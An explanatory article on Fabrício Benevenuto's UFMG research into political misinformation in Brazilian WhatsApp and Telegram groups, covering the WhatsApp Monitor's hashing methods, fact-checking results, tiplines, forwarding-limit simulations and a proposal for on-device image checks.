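# Fabrício Benevenuto on misinformation, generative AI and elections in Brazil

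## Benevenuto and the system for monitoring political WhatsApp groups

Fabrício Benevenuto is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. He studies how misinformation, meaning false or misleading content shared knowingly or not, spreads on social media and messaging apps. In 2018 his group built the first system that could identify the images, videos, recordings and texts people were sharing most in Brazil's political WhatsApp groups.

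Benevenuto received his doctorate from UFMG in 2010 and is now an associate professor there. His biography on the website of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) lists a national prize for his thesis and a Humboldt fellowship at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. His earlier subjects included social networks and video spam, according to the São Paulo research funder FAPESP. Nearly all of the WhatsApp research is joint work. Gustavo Resende and Philipe Melo led the first papers, and Melo was Benevenuto's doctoral student at the time. Jussara Almeida at UFMG, Johnnatan Messias and Kiran Garimella are frequent co-authors. The WhatsApp monitoring system belongs to a UFMG programme called Eleições sem Fake ("Elections without Fake"), which offers journalists and researchers tools for monitoring elections, including one that tracks political advertising on Facebook.

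### Why WhatsApp matters in Brazilian politics

During the 2018 election, WhatsApp had 120 million users in a country of about 200 million people, according to Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute. The app is popular partly because most Brazilian mobile plans do not count its data against the customer's allowance, a practice known as zero-rating. In *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Benevenuto and his co-authors describe how people on low incomes come to treat the free apps as if they were the whole internet. When a dubious story reaches them on WhatsApp, they may find it hard to check it elsewhere.

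Much of the political talk on WhatsApp happens in group chats, which in 2018 could hold up to 256 people. A group is private by default, and its administrator decides who gets in. But every group has an invitation link, and once somebody posts it on Twitter or a website, anyone who finds it can join. The researchers call groups shared this way public groups. Campaigners open them to gather supporters who do not know each other.

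WhatsApp also uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipients can read a message, not the company. Messages don't show a count of likes and shares, as posts on Facebook and Twitter do, and each copy of a photo is a separate message with no link to the others. A forwarded photo doesn't show the name of the person who made it. But the app makes mass distribution easy. In 2018 a user could forward a message to 20 chats, and could "broadcast" a message to a list of up to 256 contacts at once. If each of those contacts broadcast it to 256 others, two steps would reach 65,536 people.

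Fact-checkers had little information to work with. Cristina Tardáguila, director of the fact-checking agency Lupa, relied on readers to send in suspicious messages. From these she could learn that a rumour existed, but hardly anything about how far it had spread. Fact-checkers worry about reach because debunking a story that almost nobody has seen gives it publicity.

### From an invitation link to a ranked list

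The researchers joined the groups. Members receive every message in readable form on their own phones, so the researchers did not need to break the encryption.

The researchers looked for groups by searching Google, Twitter and Facebook for the web address that begins every WhatsApp invitation, together with a word from a dictionary of Brazilian politics. Resende, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp*, describe the dictionary as a list of politicians, parties and terms associated with political extremism. The search produced 3,444 distinct links, of which 1,828 still worked. Many led to groups unrelated to politics, which the researchers identified by reading the group names and removed by hand.

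Joining a group requires a phone with a WhatsApp account, and the phones' memory limited the size of the project. The earliest version, described in *A System for Monitoring Public Political Groups in WhatsApp* (Resende, Messias et al., 2018), followed 127 groups with three phones. By the first round of the presidential election in October 2018, the system was following 364 groups, and Benevenuto told Poynter that the team was using five phones. The papers mention a script for joining groups in bulk, but Benevenuto described joining as the only manual step.

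After that, software downloaded all of the members' posts once a day through the version of WhatsApp that runs in a web browser. It replaced each telephone number and user name with an anonymous identifier and discarded the originals. The first version kept the area code so the researchers could see which states the members came from.

The system then recognises copies of images using a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The usual version of the algorithm shrinks the image to a small greyscale square, separates it into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps only the coarse ones. For each of 64 coarse patterns, it writes a 1 if the pattern is stronger than the median and a 0 if it is weaker. Recompression damages fine detail, so it changes few of these digits.

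For audio and video, the system uses a cruder method, a checksum, which is a number computed from every bit of the file. Changing a single bit produces a completely different result. Melo, Messias and colleagues (2019) justify this choice in *WhatsApp Monitor* by arguing that people tend to forward recordings without editing them. For long texts, the system uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. Two chain messages with 50 distinct words each, 45 of them shared, score 45/55, or about 0.82.

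Finally, the system counts the copies and displays a daily ranking for each type of content on a password-protected dashboard, the WhatsApp Monitor. Suppose that on a Tuesday people post the same doctored photo 60 times, in 40 of the monitored groups, from 52 different numbers. On the phones these are separate messages, but all 60 files have the same fingerprint, so the database merges them into a single entry with 60 shares, 40 groups and 52 users. A joke that a few enthusiasts posted 25 times ranks lower, and the hundreds of pictures that appeared only once come last. A journalist who logs in on Wednesday sees the doctored photo first. She can open the list of groups where it appeared or search Google for other places where the image is online.

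Poynter reviewed the system's dashboard for the week before the runoff of 28 October 2018. The top-ranked image on 22 October had been posted by 74 users in 46 groups. The second-ranked image on 23 October had been posted by 83 users in 56 groups, about one in six of the groups the system monitored.

The matching misses some copies, such as screenshots, whose added borders and buttons change the coarse pattern and so the fingerprint. The dashboard counted that image from 22 October in 46 groups, but screenshots of it appeared in a further 117 during the week. The count for any one picture is therefore better read as a minimum.

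Ranking by number of shares has another weakness, which is that a few users can move a text up the list by posting it repeatedly. UFMG's *Pesquisa Eleitoral no Telegram* (2022), which applied the same method to Telegram, ranked third a text that two users had posted 15 times in three groups, and fourth a text that five users had posted 13 times in ten groups. Most people would say the fourth-placed text had spread further. The dashboard also shows the number of users and groups next to the number of shares, so a careful reader can correct for this.

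### The newsrooms, the court and the 2022 election

Journalists first used the data in May 2018, when a truck drivers' strike, organised largely over WhatsApp, blocked roads across the country. The BBC and the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo were among the outlets that published stories based on it. In the election that autumn, the system supplied material to Comprova, a joint project of 24 Brazilian newsrooms to check misleading content, and to Lupa, which examined the 50 images that appeared most often in the groups.

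The number of people with access is less certain. Melo and colleagues reported more than a hundred journalists and three fact-checking agencies in 2019, while the 2024 article gives hundreds of journalists and five agencies. The three agencies were those that named the system as a source, which may explain part of the difference.

The team kept collecting messages after the vote, and the Monitor was in use during the Amazon fires of 2019 and the COVID-19 pandemic. For his doctoral thesis, *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Melo (2022) could draw on more than 10 million messages from over three years. For the 2022 election, UFMG followed more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups.

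By then many political activists were also using Telegram, which allows groups of up to 200,000 members and channels where only administrators post but any number of people can subscribe. In *Telegram Monitor*, Júnior, Melo and colleagues (2022) describe a sister system that covered 232 Brazilian political groups and channels. About two thirds of these had more than 256 members or subscribers, the limit for a WhatsApp group in 2018. Weekly traffic in the groups and channels rose from about 20,000 messages in 2020 to almost 80,000 in early 2021.

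Collecting data was easier on Telegram, which offers an official interface for programs and usually lets new members read a group's entire history. On WhatsApp, the researchers saw only messages posted after they had joined a group.

The 2024 article wrongly describes conversations on both apps as end-to-end encrypted. WhatsApp conversations are, but on Telegram only "secret chats" between two people are, and a user has to switch them on. In ordinary chats, groups and channels, Telegram encrypts messages on their way to its servers, but the company holds the keys and can read what it stores there. This matters for policy because Telegram, unlike WhatsApp, can read what circulates in its groups, including all the groups and channels in the UFMG sample. The obstacle for Brazilian officials was Telegram's lack of cooperation. Júnior and colleagues noted in early 2022 that the company had no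 office in Brazil and had so far ignored the authorities.

Those authorities included the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections and sets the rules for campaigning. The court had said in 2018 that it was considering a partnership with the university. Under the eventual agreement, which the TSE has put online, UFMG agrees to send the court alerts from its monitoring of social networks and public messaging groups, and to train court staff. UFMG supplies only what its resources allow, and either side can withdraw at any time. The court's main concern in 2022 was false claims about the voting process.

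UFMG also prepared data for the investigative news agency Agência Pública. One set of reports, including UFMG's *Pesquisa Eleitoral no WhatsApp* (2022), covered messages about opinion polls, and a later report, UFMG's *Mensagens sobre Crime Organizado no WhatsApp* (2022), covered messages about organised crime. For the Telegram report on polls, the researchers collected all messages from 16 August to 6 September that contained the word *pesquisa* or a phrase such as *pesquisa eleitoral*. This gave them 910 messages by 330 users in 76 groups and channels, and they then ranked the texts. The filter also caught unrelated messages, because *pesquisa* can mean a poll, a piece of research or a web search. The thirteenth text on the list, for example, is an advertisement for an online encyclopedia of conspiracy theories that tells readers to click on the search icon. The ranking is therefore a poor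 measure of how much people were talking about polls, though it is a good way to find messages worth reading.

The group's accounts of when the first Monitor stopped differ slightly. It ran from 2018 to 2023 according to the 2024 article, but Silva, Kansaon and colleagues write in *Monitor de WhatsApp 2.0* (October 2024) that journalists and researchers used it until December 2022. Their paper presents a successor that was then monitoring more than 1,200 public political groups. The new version updates in real time instead of once a day and transcribes speech so that users can search it. Users can also upload a picture to find identical or similar images, which should help with altered copies.

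A version of the system was running in 2024, the year of Brazil's municipal elections. It is unclear whether it also ran during the 2026 presidential campaign. If it did, it needed to cover WhatsApp's newer channels as well as groups. A channel that the congressman André Janones set up to rally support for President Lula's re-election had about 3.2 million subscribers, according to *Flávio pede derrubada de canal pró-Lula; TSE cobra esclarecimentos* (Altoé, 2026). WhatsApp groups could have up to 1,024 members by 2024, so it would take more than 3,000 of them to hold that many people. The TSE considered blocking channels that backed Lula and his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro, according to *TSE cogitou bloquear canais de WhatsApp de Lula e Flávio* (Estado de Minas, 2026). A draft by the judge André Mendonça targeted channels with more than 200,000 followers, but the judge Kassio Nunes Marques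 backed away from the idea once it became public.

### What the system cannot see

The Monitor covers only public groups that the researchers found and had room on their phones to join. It misses one-to-one chats, family groups, and any group whose link nobody posted. Its data from the 2018 campaign came from 18,725 telephone numbers, while WhatsApp had 120 million users in Brazil. Nobody can say how typical the sample was even of public groups because, as Resende and colleagues point out, WhatsApp does not publish how many groups exist.

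The private messages missing from the data may well account for most of the false news on WhatsApp. The same paper cites an estimate that family groups accounted for 51% of the spread of false news on WhatsApp during the 2018 election. Benevenuto told Poynter that false content moves between public groups and then quickly reaches private chats through forwarding and broadcasts. I think much of it likely spreads this way, but the data cannot confirm it because they cover only public groups.

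The sample also leans to the right. Of the first 127 groups, 18 supported Jair Bolsonaro and another 8 were generally right-wing, while 9 supported Lula and the search found no general left-wing groups. A message popular among Bolsonaro's supporters could therefore appear in more of the monitored groups, so a higher ranking does not by itself show that one camp shared more falsehoods than the other. The counts also don't show how many people read a message. A photo posted in 56 groups of at most 256 members could have reached about 14,000 people or far fewer.

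The researchers joined groups to copy what people wrote there, and the members had not consented to take part in a study. The team argues that anyone with the link could have done the same, and that WhatsApp's privacy policy tells users that other group members can see their name and number. The researchers also kept no names or numbers, and they gave access only to journalists and researchers they had approved. Melo and colleagues maintain on those grounds that the collection does not violate WhatsApp's terms of service.

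These precautions deal with the most obvious harm, a leaked list of telephone numbers tied to political opinions, but they do less to protect the content. A voice message or a family photo can identify someone without a number attached, and the dashboard shows approved users the names of the groups where an item appeared. Someone who joins a group of 200 fellow supporters may also not expect a university to store the conversation, even if the link was posted openly. Some administrators evidently did not want the researchers there, as Melo's thesis includes a measurement of how long the researchers' account lasted in WhatsApp groups before it was banned.

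## What the monitored groups showed

Resende and colleagues compared two periods in *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp*, the main analysis of the 2018 data. During the truck drivers' strike, from 21 May to 2 June, they followed 141 groups, in which 5,272 users posted 121,781 messages. During the campaign for the first round of the presidential election, from 16 August to 7 October, they followed 364 groups, in which 18,725 users posted 789,914 messages.

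About three quarters of the election messages were plain text. Images were the most common media, at 110,954, followed by 73,310 videos and 14,488 audio recordings. Three volunteers sorted the 100 most-shared election images by type and classified about 80% as political. In a similar sample from the strike, only half were political, and jokes and messages of support for the drivers were more common.

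Most images in the monitored groups appeared only once. In his master's thesis on the election data, *Analyzing Information Dissemination in Publicly Accessible Politically Oriented WhatsApp Groups*, Resende (2019) merged the copies and counted 69,685 distinct images. Only 13,688 of them appeared more than once, and none appeared more than 125 times. Images could still spread from group to group, because 206 of the 333 groups where people posted images during the campaign formed a single network linked by shared members.

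### Two ways of finding false images

The researchers could not check almost 70,000 images themselves, so they gave the professional fact-checking agency Lupa 61 of the most-shared images from the campaign. Lupa set aside 14 that made no factual claims. Of the remaining 47, other agencies had already found 17 to be false and 5 to be true. The other 25 were misleading or inconclusive.

The second method was automatic. Software submitted images to Google's reverse image search, which looks for web pages containing the same picture. If the results included a page from one of six Brazilian fact-checking sites, the software labeled the image with the verdict on that page. According to Resende's thesis, the software searched only for images that had appeared more than once. It found 70 false images from the election campaign and 2 from the strike.

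Only two images were found by both methods, so the combined list has 17 + 70 − 2 = 85 false images. Fact-checkers had already debunked all 17 images on Lupa's list, yet the automatic search found just 2 of them. Resende and colleagues expected to have caught most of the images containing misinformation, especially the influential ones. With such a small overlap, they probably missed many, and 85 is best read as a minimum.

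### How the false images spread

The 85 images appeared 1,168 times. These posts made up only about 1% of all image posts, but they appeared in 157 groups, more than two fifths of the total. About 5.7% of the users who posted images posted at least one of the 85.

False images appeared about 14 times on average, while the unchecked images averaged fewer than two. This doesn't show that false images spread better than true ones, because Lupa looked only at popular images, the automatic search skipped any that had appeared only once, and fact-checkers tend to investigate rumours that are already circulating, so an obscure false image would most likely have ended up among the unchecked ones.

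The same problem affects the paper's finding on speed. False images reappeared within 100 minutes of their previous posting in 60% of cases, compared with 40% for unchecked images. But both kinds circulated for about the same length of time, and an image posted 14 times in four days will have shorter gaps between postings than one posted twice in the same period.

To see where the false images came from, the researchers drew a map of the groups, with an arrow from the group where an image first appeared to each group where it appeared later. Many of the arrows started from a few groups. Some large groups of Bolsonaro supporters received many false images but were rarely the first to have them. The researchers concluded that a small number of groups accounted for much of the spread, but didn't give the proportion. Part of the pattern is probably due to size, because the group where the most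 false images first appeared also had the most users posting images and the most images overall. The map also covers only the monitored groups, so an image could have come from a private chat before it appeared in any of them.

Finally, Resende and colleagues compared when each image reached the monitored groups with when Google first indexed it on the web. They report in the introduction that 30% of the false images appeared on WhatsApp first, but in the results section they give 35% and add that another 20% appeared in both places on the same day. Only 3% of unchecked images appeared on WhatsApp first. They suggest that WhatsApp was a source of false images for the rest of the web.

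That may well be right, but the method exaggerates the contrast. Every image that the automatic search labelled false was on at least one web page, the fact-checker's own. An image that circulated only on WhatsApp until a fact-checker debunked it would therefore count as having appeared on WhatsApp first. An unchecked image that never left WhatsApp has no web date, so it is left out of the comparison. An image could also have been on WhatsApp for days before it reached a monitored group, which would cause an error in the other direction.

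### Lupa's review of the 50 most-shared images

The best-known figures come from a separate review, in which Lupa checked the 50 most-shared images from 347 groups. Benevenuto, Lupa's director Cristina Tardáguila and Pablo Ortellado of the University of São Paulo published the results in the New York Times in October 2018. The Daily Tribune reprinted their article as *WhatsApp can stop fake news poisoning Brazilian politics*. Lupa judged 8 images completely false. Another 16 were real pictures taken out of context or combined with distorted data, 4 made claims with no trustworthy public source, and only 4 were fully true. Poynter, working from Lupa's analysis, described the remaining 18 as "somewhere in the middle".

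Later publications give three different percentages for this review. The newspaper article reports that 56% of the images were misleading. The 2024 article *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* reports that nearly 92% were "fake or misleading". *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) gives 88%, and a Brazilian textbook chapter, *Desinformacao em Plataformas Digitais* (2023), repeats that number. The percentages differ because the publications treat the 18 images in the middle differently.

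| What the figure counts | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely false | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| False, out of context or based on distorted data | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| The same, plus unsubstantiated claims | 28 of 50 | 56% |
| The same 28, leaving out the 18 in the middle | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Everything except the fully true images | 46 of 50 | 92% |

The 88% calculation is a reconstruction, since Reis and colleagues don't explain their figure, but it fits the published counts. The 92% figure is correct only as the share of images that were not fully true. Calling all of those "fake or misleading" assumes that every image in the middle was misleading, but some may simply have been opinions, as some images on the list of 61 were. Even the 56% includes four unsubstantiated claims that Lupa had not shown to be false. The counts support the more modest claim that about half of the most-shared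 images were false or misleading and very few were entirely true.

The most-shared image was a black-and-white photo of Fidel Castro with a young woman. The caption identified her as Dilma Rousseff, the former president from the left-wing Workers' Party, and presented her as Castro's "socialist student". The photo dates from April 1959, when Rousseff was 11, so she cannot be the young woman. The newspaper article describes a real photo of another woman with a false caption, while Resende and colleagues call it an edited image. The article suggests such images were effective because many middle-class Brazilians dislike communism.

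Supporters of both main candidates shared false images. Bolsonaro's supporters posted pictures calling various politicians communists, including some from the centre right. Another false image showed former president Lula with the man who stabbed Bolsonaro at a rally in September. Supporters of Fernando Haddad, the Workers' Party candidate, more often distorted Bolsonaro's positions on taxes and the minimum wage. Some also shared a photo of Bolsonaro smiling as he entered a hospital, as proof that he had staged the stabbing, but the photo was taken before the attack.

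None of these publications reports how many of the 50 images favoured each side. Benevenuto told RioOnWatch, for *How WhatsApp Turned Brazil’s 2018 Elections Upside-Down*, that Bolsonaro dominated the discussion in most of the 272 groups the team had analysed by then. The sample leaned to the right, so this is weak evidence about WhatsApp as a whole.

Before the runoff, many of the rumours were about the vote itself. The image at the top of the Monitor's list on 22 October showed voting machines in the back of a government pickup truck. According to Poynter, WhatsApp users claimed that three of the four machines were already full of votes for Haddad.

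### Text messages and a public dataset

False texts are harder to trace than false images because people can easily reword them. *Analyzing Textual (Mis)Information Shared in WhatsApp Groups* (Resende, Melo and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem, as does Resende's thesis. To leave out greetings and small talk, Resende kept only messages of at least 180 characters. He treated two messages as copies if their Jaccard index, the measure of shared words that the Monitor also uses, was above 0.7. This reduced 59,979 messages to 37,674 distinct texts, which he compared with claims that six fact-checking sites had debunked.

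Resende found that the false texts covered fewer topics than the unchecked ones and spread more virally. They also contained more "insight" words, a category in a standard psychological dictionary that includes "know" and "think". Resende considers such words typical of chain messages. But fact-checkers had again chosen which claims to investigate, so the false texts they identified may differ from those that nobody reports.

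Reis and colleagues, again including Benevenuto, then released a set of false images for other researchers to use. It contains 135 images from the 2018 Brazilian election and 897 from the 2019 Indian election, with anonymous records of when and in which groups each one appeared. The Brazilian images were shared 2,209 times by 919 users in 184 groups, and the Indian ones 57,766 times in 2,662 groups.

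To build it, the team collected images from more than 400 political groups in Brazil and more than 5,000 in India. They also downloaded over 100,000 images from Brazilian fact-checking sites and about 20,000 from Indian ones. They compared the two collections using PDQ, Facebook's 256-digit perceptual hash, which can match pictures even after someone has cropped them slightly or added a little text. They read the fact-checkers' verdicts by hand, keeping only images labelled false, and also ran the reverse image search from the earlier study.

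In India, three journalists labelled another 2,500 images and found 605 that contained misinformation. The team did not do this in Brazil, which probably explains much of the difference between the 897 images in the Indian set and the 135 in the Brazilian one. These totals therefore don't show which election had more false images.

Researchers can use the dataset to look for patterns common to both elections, or to train and test software that detects false images. For comparison, it also includes a random selection of images from each country and a set that fact-checkers had not found false. Reis and colleagues warn that they cannot say how many false images their dataset misses. *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp* (2023) describes a way of scoring images by how likely they are to be fake, tested on 4,524 distinct images from the Brazilian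 election, collected from 414 WhatsApp groups.

### How far the findings generalise

The monitored groups may not represent WhatsApp well, and the 50 images that Lupa reviewed were far from typical even of those groups. Even if each had matched the record of 125 appearances, the 50 would have made up less than 6% of the image posts in the campaign.

The share of false images seems to be lower among images that were shared less. The Indian journalists found 605 false images in their sample of 2,500, or 24%, even though 2,000 of the sample were the most-shared images in the data. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 13% of all images in Indian public groups were false or misleading. Brazil may differ from India, but these figures are a good reason not to apply Lupa's 56% to all the images in the groups, let alone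 to everything on WhatsApp.

Falsehoods do seem to recur among the most-shared items. During the COVID-19 pandemic, seven of the ten most-shared images in another analysis contained false information or helped spread it, according to IHU Unisinos (2020), the website of a Brazilian university institute. Benevenuto said this was because messages that shock or disgust people, or turn them against an enemy, spread much more.

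Researchers can also study WhatsApp through a tipline, a phone number to which people forward suspicious messages for checking. Tiplines can collect material from private chats, which the Monitor cannot reach. The newsroom project Comprova ran one in 2018, and First Draft's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* reports that many of the submissions were real pictures with partisan captions. The themes were similar to those UFMG had found in public groups, which is some evidence that those themes were not peculiar to the groups.

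*Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) examines 49,422 submissions from 14,959 people to the tiplines of three fact-checkers. Videos were the most common type, with 16,604 submissions compared with 11,463 for images, whereas images had been well ahead of videos in the 2018 groups. This could reflect a change in habits over four years, or people may be more likely to ask for help with a video. The most frequent false claim, made in a video submitted 210 times, was that a vote would not count if the voter pressed the confirm button too quickly.

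Tiplines have their own bias, because they receive only what somebody doubts and bothers to send. They also miss some of what is circulating. Hale and colleagues found that the number of different texts kept rising roughly in line with the number of users, so more users would probably have brought in claims that the fact-checkers never saw.

*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compared a tipline with public groups for the 2019 Indian election, a comparison Hale and colleagues did not make for their own tiplines. Of the images that appeared at least 100 times in public groups, 67% also reached the tipline. But only 25% of the roughly 23,600 distinct images on the tipline appeared in the public groups. Many of the rest were probably circulating in private chats or smaller groups.

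The result was different for texts. Kazemi and colleagues identified 257 checkable claims that had reached the tipline in at least five different wordings, and 93% of them matched a message in the public groups. Monitoring public groups may therefore be better for tracking which stories are circulating than for tracking which pictures people are seeing.

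## Proposals to slow or label false messages

On 17 October 2018, in their New York Times article on Lupa's 50 images, Tardáguila, Benevenuto and Ortellado asked WhatsApp to make three changes in Brazil until the presidential runoff on 28 October. They wanted the company to cut the forwarding limit from 20 chats to five, already the limit in India, to limit broadcasts to fewer than 256 contacts, and to cap new groups at fewer members than existing ones. Benevenuto told Poynter that the idea was "like putting Brazil in quarantine". The three writers argued that the changes would not threaten privacy or free expression, because none of them required anyone to read messages.

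Tardáguila said she had turned to the newspaper because WhatsApp always refused to comment. The company did answer the three proposals that week, saying there was not enough time to implement them. The writers disagreed. In the text The Daily Tribune reprinted, they pointed out that WhatsApp had needed only a few days to start making adjustments in India.

WhatsApp adopted none of the three measures before the vote. *Despite Brazil election turmoil, Facebook stands by WhatsApp limits* (Haynes and Boadle, 2018) reports that Victoria Grand, WhatsApp's vice-president for policy, told journalists on 23 October that the company was "pretty comfortable with that number 20". WhatsApp also faced opposing pressure from Bolsonaro, who had promised to fight for the right to forward messages to hundreds of contacts.

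In *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, Chris Daniels, another WhatsApp vice-president, defended the app as a private service. He wrote that over 90% of messages in Brazil were one-to-one, that most groups had about six people, and that reaching a million people would take over 4,000 groups. But with 256 members each, about 3,900 groups would be enough, and just 200 people could reach them by forwarding a message to 20 groups each, if the groups didn't overlap. Daniels also wrote that the company was labeling forwarded messages, banning spam accounts in bulk and running an advertising campaign meant to reach 50 million Brazilians.

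### Where the forwarding limits came from

In *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, Benevenuto and his co-authors recall that WhatsApp suspended 100,000 accounts two days after their proposal, and limited forwarding worldwide two months later. There is only weak evidence that the newspaper article containing the proposal caused these changes.

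The suspensions were more likely part of WhatsApp's action against spam. On 18 October, the day after the article, Folha de S.Paulo reported that businessmen were paying for bulk messages against Bolsonaro's opponent. WhatsApp then banned the accounts of the companies involved and sent them cease-and-desist letters, according to WTVQ's *WhatsApp tells companies to stop spam amid Brazil elections*. It had also banned hundreds of thousands of accounts for spam since August.

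WhatsApp limited forwarding worldwide three months after the article. The limit originated in India, where false rumours on WhatsApp had led to lynchings and the government demanded action, as Time later reported. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), a blog post of 19 July, announced a worldwide test of forwarding limits, with a lower limit for India. On 21 January 2019, WhatsApp updated the post to extend the Indian limit to everyone, and credited the six-month test.

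| Date | Forwarding limit |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20 chats, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 chats everywhere |
| April 2020 | 1 chat for messages already forwarded many times, 5 for the rest |

Daniels says that before July 2018 users could forward a message to everyone in their address book, but researchers usually give the old limit as 256.

Other governments had also been pressing WhatsApp. Indonesia's communications minister said he had discussed the issue with the company for months before the change, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia. WhatsApp announced the new limit in Jakarta, where a spokesman said five was a reasonable number for reaching close friends while helping to prevent abuse, Nairobi News' *WhatsApp limits forwarding of messages to only five people* reports. The Brazilian article may have added to the pressure, but WhatsApp had already been testing the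 proposed limit for three months and did not mention the article when explaining its decision.

WhatsApp introduced the 2020 limit during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) describes it as a restriction on messages that did not originate from a close contact. WhatsApp's own figures suggest that the limits reduced forwarding. WhatsApp (2020) reported a 25% fall in forwarded messages after the earlier limits. Within about two weeks of the new limit, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

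The second figure, the 70% fall, depends on how the app counts forwards. A message gets the "forwarded many times" label only after a chain of at least five forwards. Melo's thesis shows that a popular photo can easily avoid the label. Each branch of a chain keeps its own count, so a photo that spreads widely in a few steps never reaches five. Saving the photo and sending it from the gallery also resets the count to zero. In one of Melo's diagrams, people share a photo 19 times and the label appears on just one copy. Some of the fall could therefore come from people resending files in ways the counter misses.

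### Simulating the limits

WhatsApp's totals don't show whether a forwarding limit keeps a particular falsehood from spreading. Melo, Vieira and colleagues, including Benevenuto, used a simulation to try to answer that question in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019).

The researchers used data from 414 public political groups in Brazil with 17,465 users, 5,839 groups in India with 362,739 users, and 217 groups in Indonesia with 8,388 users, all from the weeks around a national election. Two groups were connected in the network if they shared a member. The simulation used only the largest connected part of each network, because a message could never reach the isolated groups. That part contained 93% of the groups in India, 65% in Brazil and 55% in Indonesia.

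They then treated a false message as an infection, using the SEI model from epidemiology. Each user is in one of three states:

- Susceptible users have not received the message.
- Exposed users have received it in a group but have not shared it.
- Infected users have shared it.

The simulation starts with one infected user, picked at random, who sends the message to some of their groups. Every member of those groups becomes exposed. In each later round, some exposed users become infected and forward the message to their own groups, which exposes more people.

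Three parameters control the process. Virality (α) and exposure (β) are probabilities, and the forwarding limit (φ) is the largest number of groups to which an infected user can send the message. The paper's verbal definitions of α and β overlap, but the equations in Melo's thesis separate them: dS/dt = −βIS, dE/dt = βIS − αE, and dI/dt = αE. β sets how fast sharers expose new people, and α sets how fast exposed people start sharing. If α is 0.1, about a tenth of the exposed users become sharers in each round.

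The researchers compared forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. For example, one person who forwards a message to 5 groups of 256 members reaches at most 1,280 people, while 20 groups would give 5,120. If 1% of the recipients then did the same, and no groups overlapped, the second step would reach about 16,000 people under the 5-group limit and 262,000 under the 20-group limit, turning a fourfold difference into a sixteenfold one. Real groups overlap, so the true numbers would be smaller. The limit also applies to one act of forwarding, which a determined campaigner can repeat.

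In the simulation, lower limits slowed the message but did not stop it. With α and β both at 0.1, it could spread through an entire network within about 60 rounds. Melo and colleagues report in their results that the limits slow the spread tenfold, whatever the virality, but their conclusions put the delay at up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. The larger figure may describe an extreme case, but they don't explain the difference, so tenfold is safer to quote.

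The tenfold delay comes mainly from the Indian data. Melo's thesis explains that cutting the forwarding limit from 20 to five hardly affected users in the Brazilian and Indonesian data, because few of them belonged to more than five groups. The thesis also simulated a limit of one, which made a clear difference in every network.

The simulation probably understates the limits' effect in Brazil. The data recorded membership only in the monitored groups, so someone who appeared in two of them could have belonged to a dozen others and had hundreds of contacts. A limit of five would restrict that person on WhatsApp but not in the simulation.

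The finding that limits cannot stop a message also calls for caution because it partly follows from the model's assumptions. In the basic version, users never lose interest or change their minds, so a message that keeps moving through a connected network will eventually infect everyone, and only the time this takes can vary.

Melo and colleagues therefore tried a version in which messages die out. A message that lasted 100 rounds still exposed more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds infected nearly all of them. But they ran this version only with a forwarding limit of five, so it doesn't show how much further messages would have travelled under a limit of 20.

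Melo's thesis also modeled fact-checks as a vaccine that makes some users immune in each round. The message quickly stopped spreading when users became immune at the same rate as it infected them. Even an immunity rate one hundredth as high kept it from reaching everybody. But these rates are assumptions, and the simulation can't show how many people a real fact-check would persuade.

The researchers also converted rounds into minutes, using the delays they had measured between posts of real images. With a limit of five, a message exposed 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes in the fastest version. In Brazil it infected about half the users in roughly two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80%.

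Of the images that people posted more than once, 80% had disappeared from the groups within two days. A tenfold delay would outlast many of them, and an image that people forget before it reaches the next group effectively stops spreading. The delay may therefore be more useful than Melo and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they call the limits "ineffective in blocking" highly viral campaigns. Chen (2019), in *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation*, read the same study more favourably, concluding that the change was working but WhatsApp could do more.

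Melo and colleagues also suggested a quarantine, in which WhatsApp would temporarily restrict forwarding by suspect users and forwarding of suspect content, especially during elections. They saw an opportunity early in a message's spread, after about 50 rounds, when many users had seen it but had not yet shared it. However, WhatsApp would have to know which content was suspect, and encryption prevents the company from seeing it.

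### Checking images on the phone

A message is readable on the phones at each end, however, and that is where Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, proposed to check it. Benevenuto was again a co-author. Their design would work as follows:

1. WhatsApp keeps a list of perceptual hashes of images that fact-checkers have found to be false.
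2. The app stores the list on every user's phone and updates it regularly.
3. When a user is about to send an image, the app computes its hash and looks for it on the list. If there is a match, the app can show a warning or refuse to send the image.
4. The app encrypts the image and sends it in the usual way.
5. The recipient's phone decrypts the image and checks it against its own copy of the list.
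6. If the image matches, the recipient sees a warning and a pointer to the fact-check, and the app can block further forwarding.

Storage should not be an obstacle. Reis and colleagues suggest compressing the list, but even uncompressed, 100,000 PDQ hashes of 256 bits each would take up about 3.2 megabytes, the size of a large photo.

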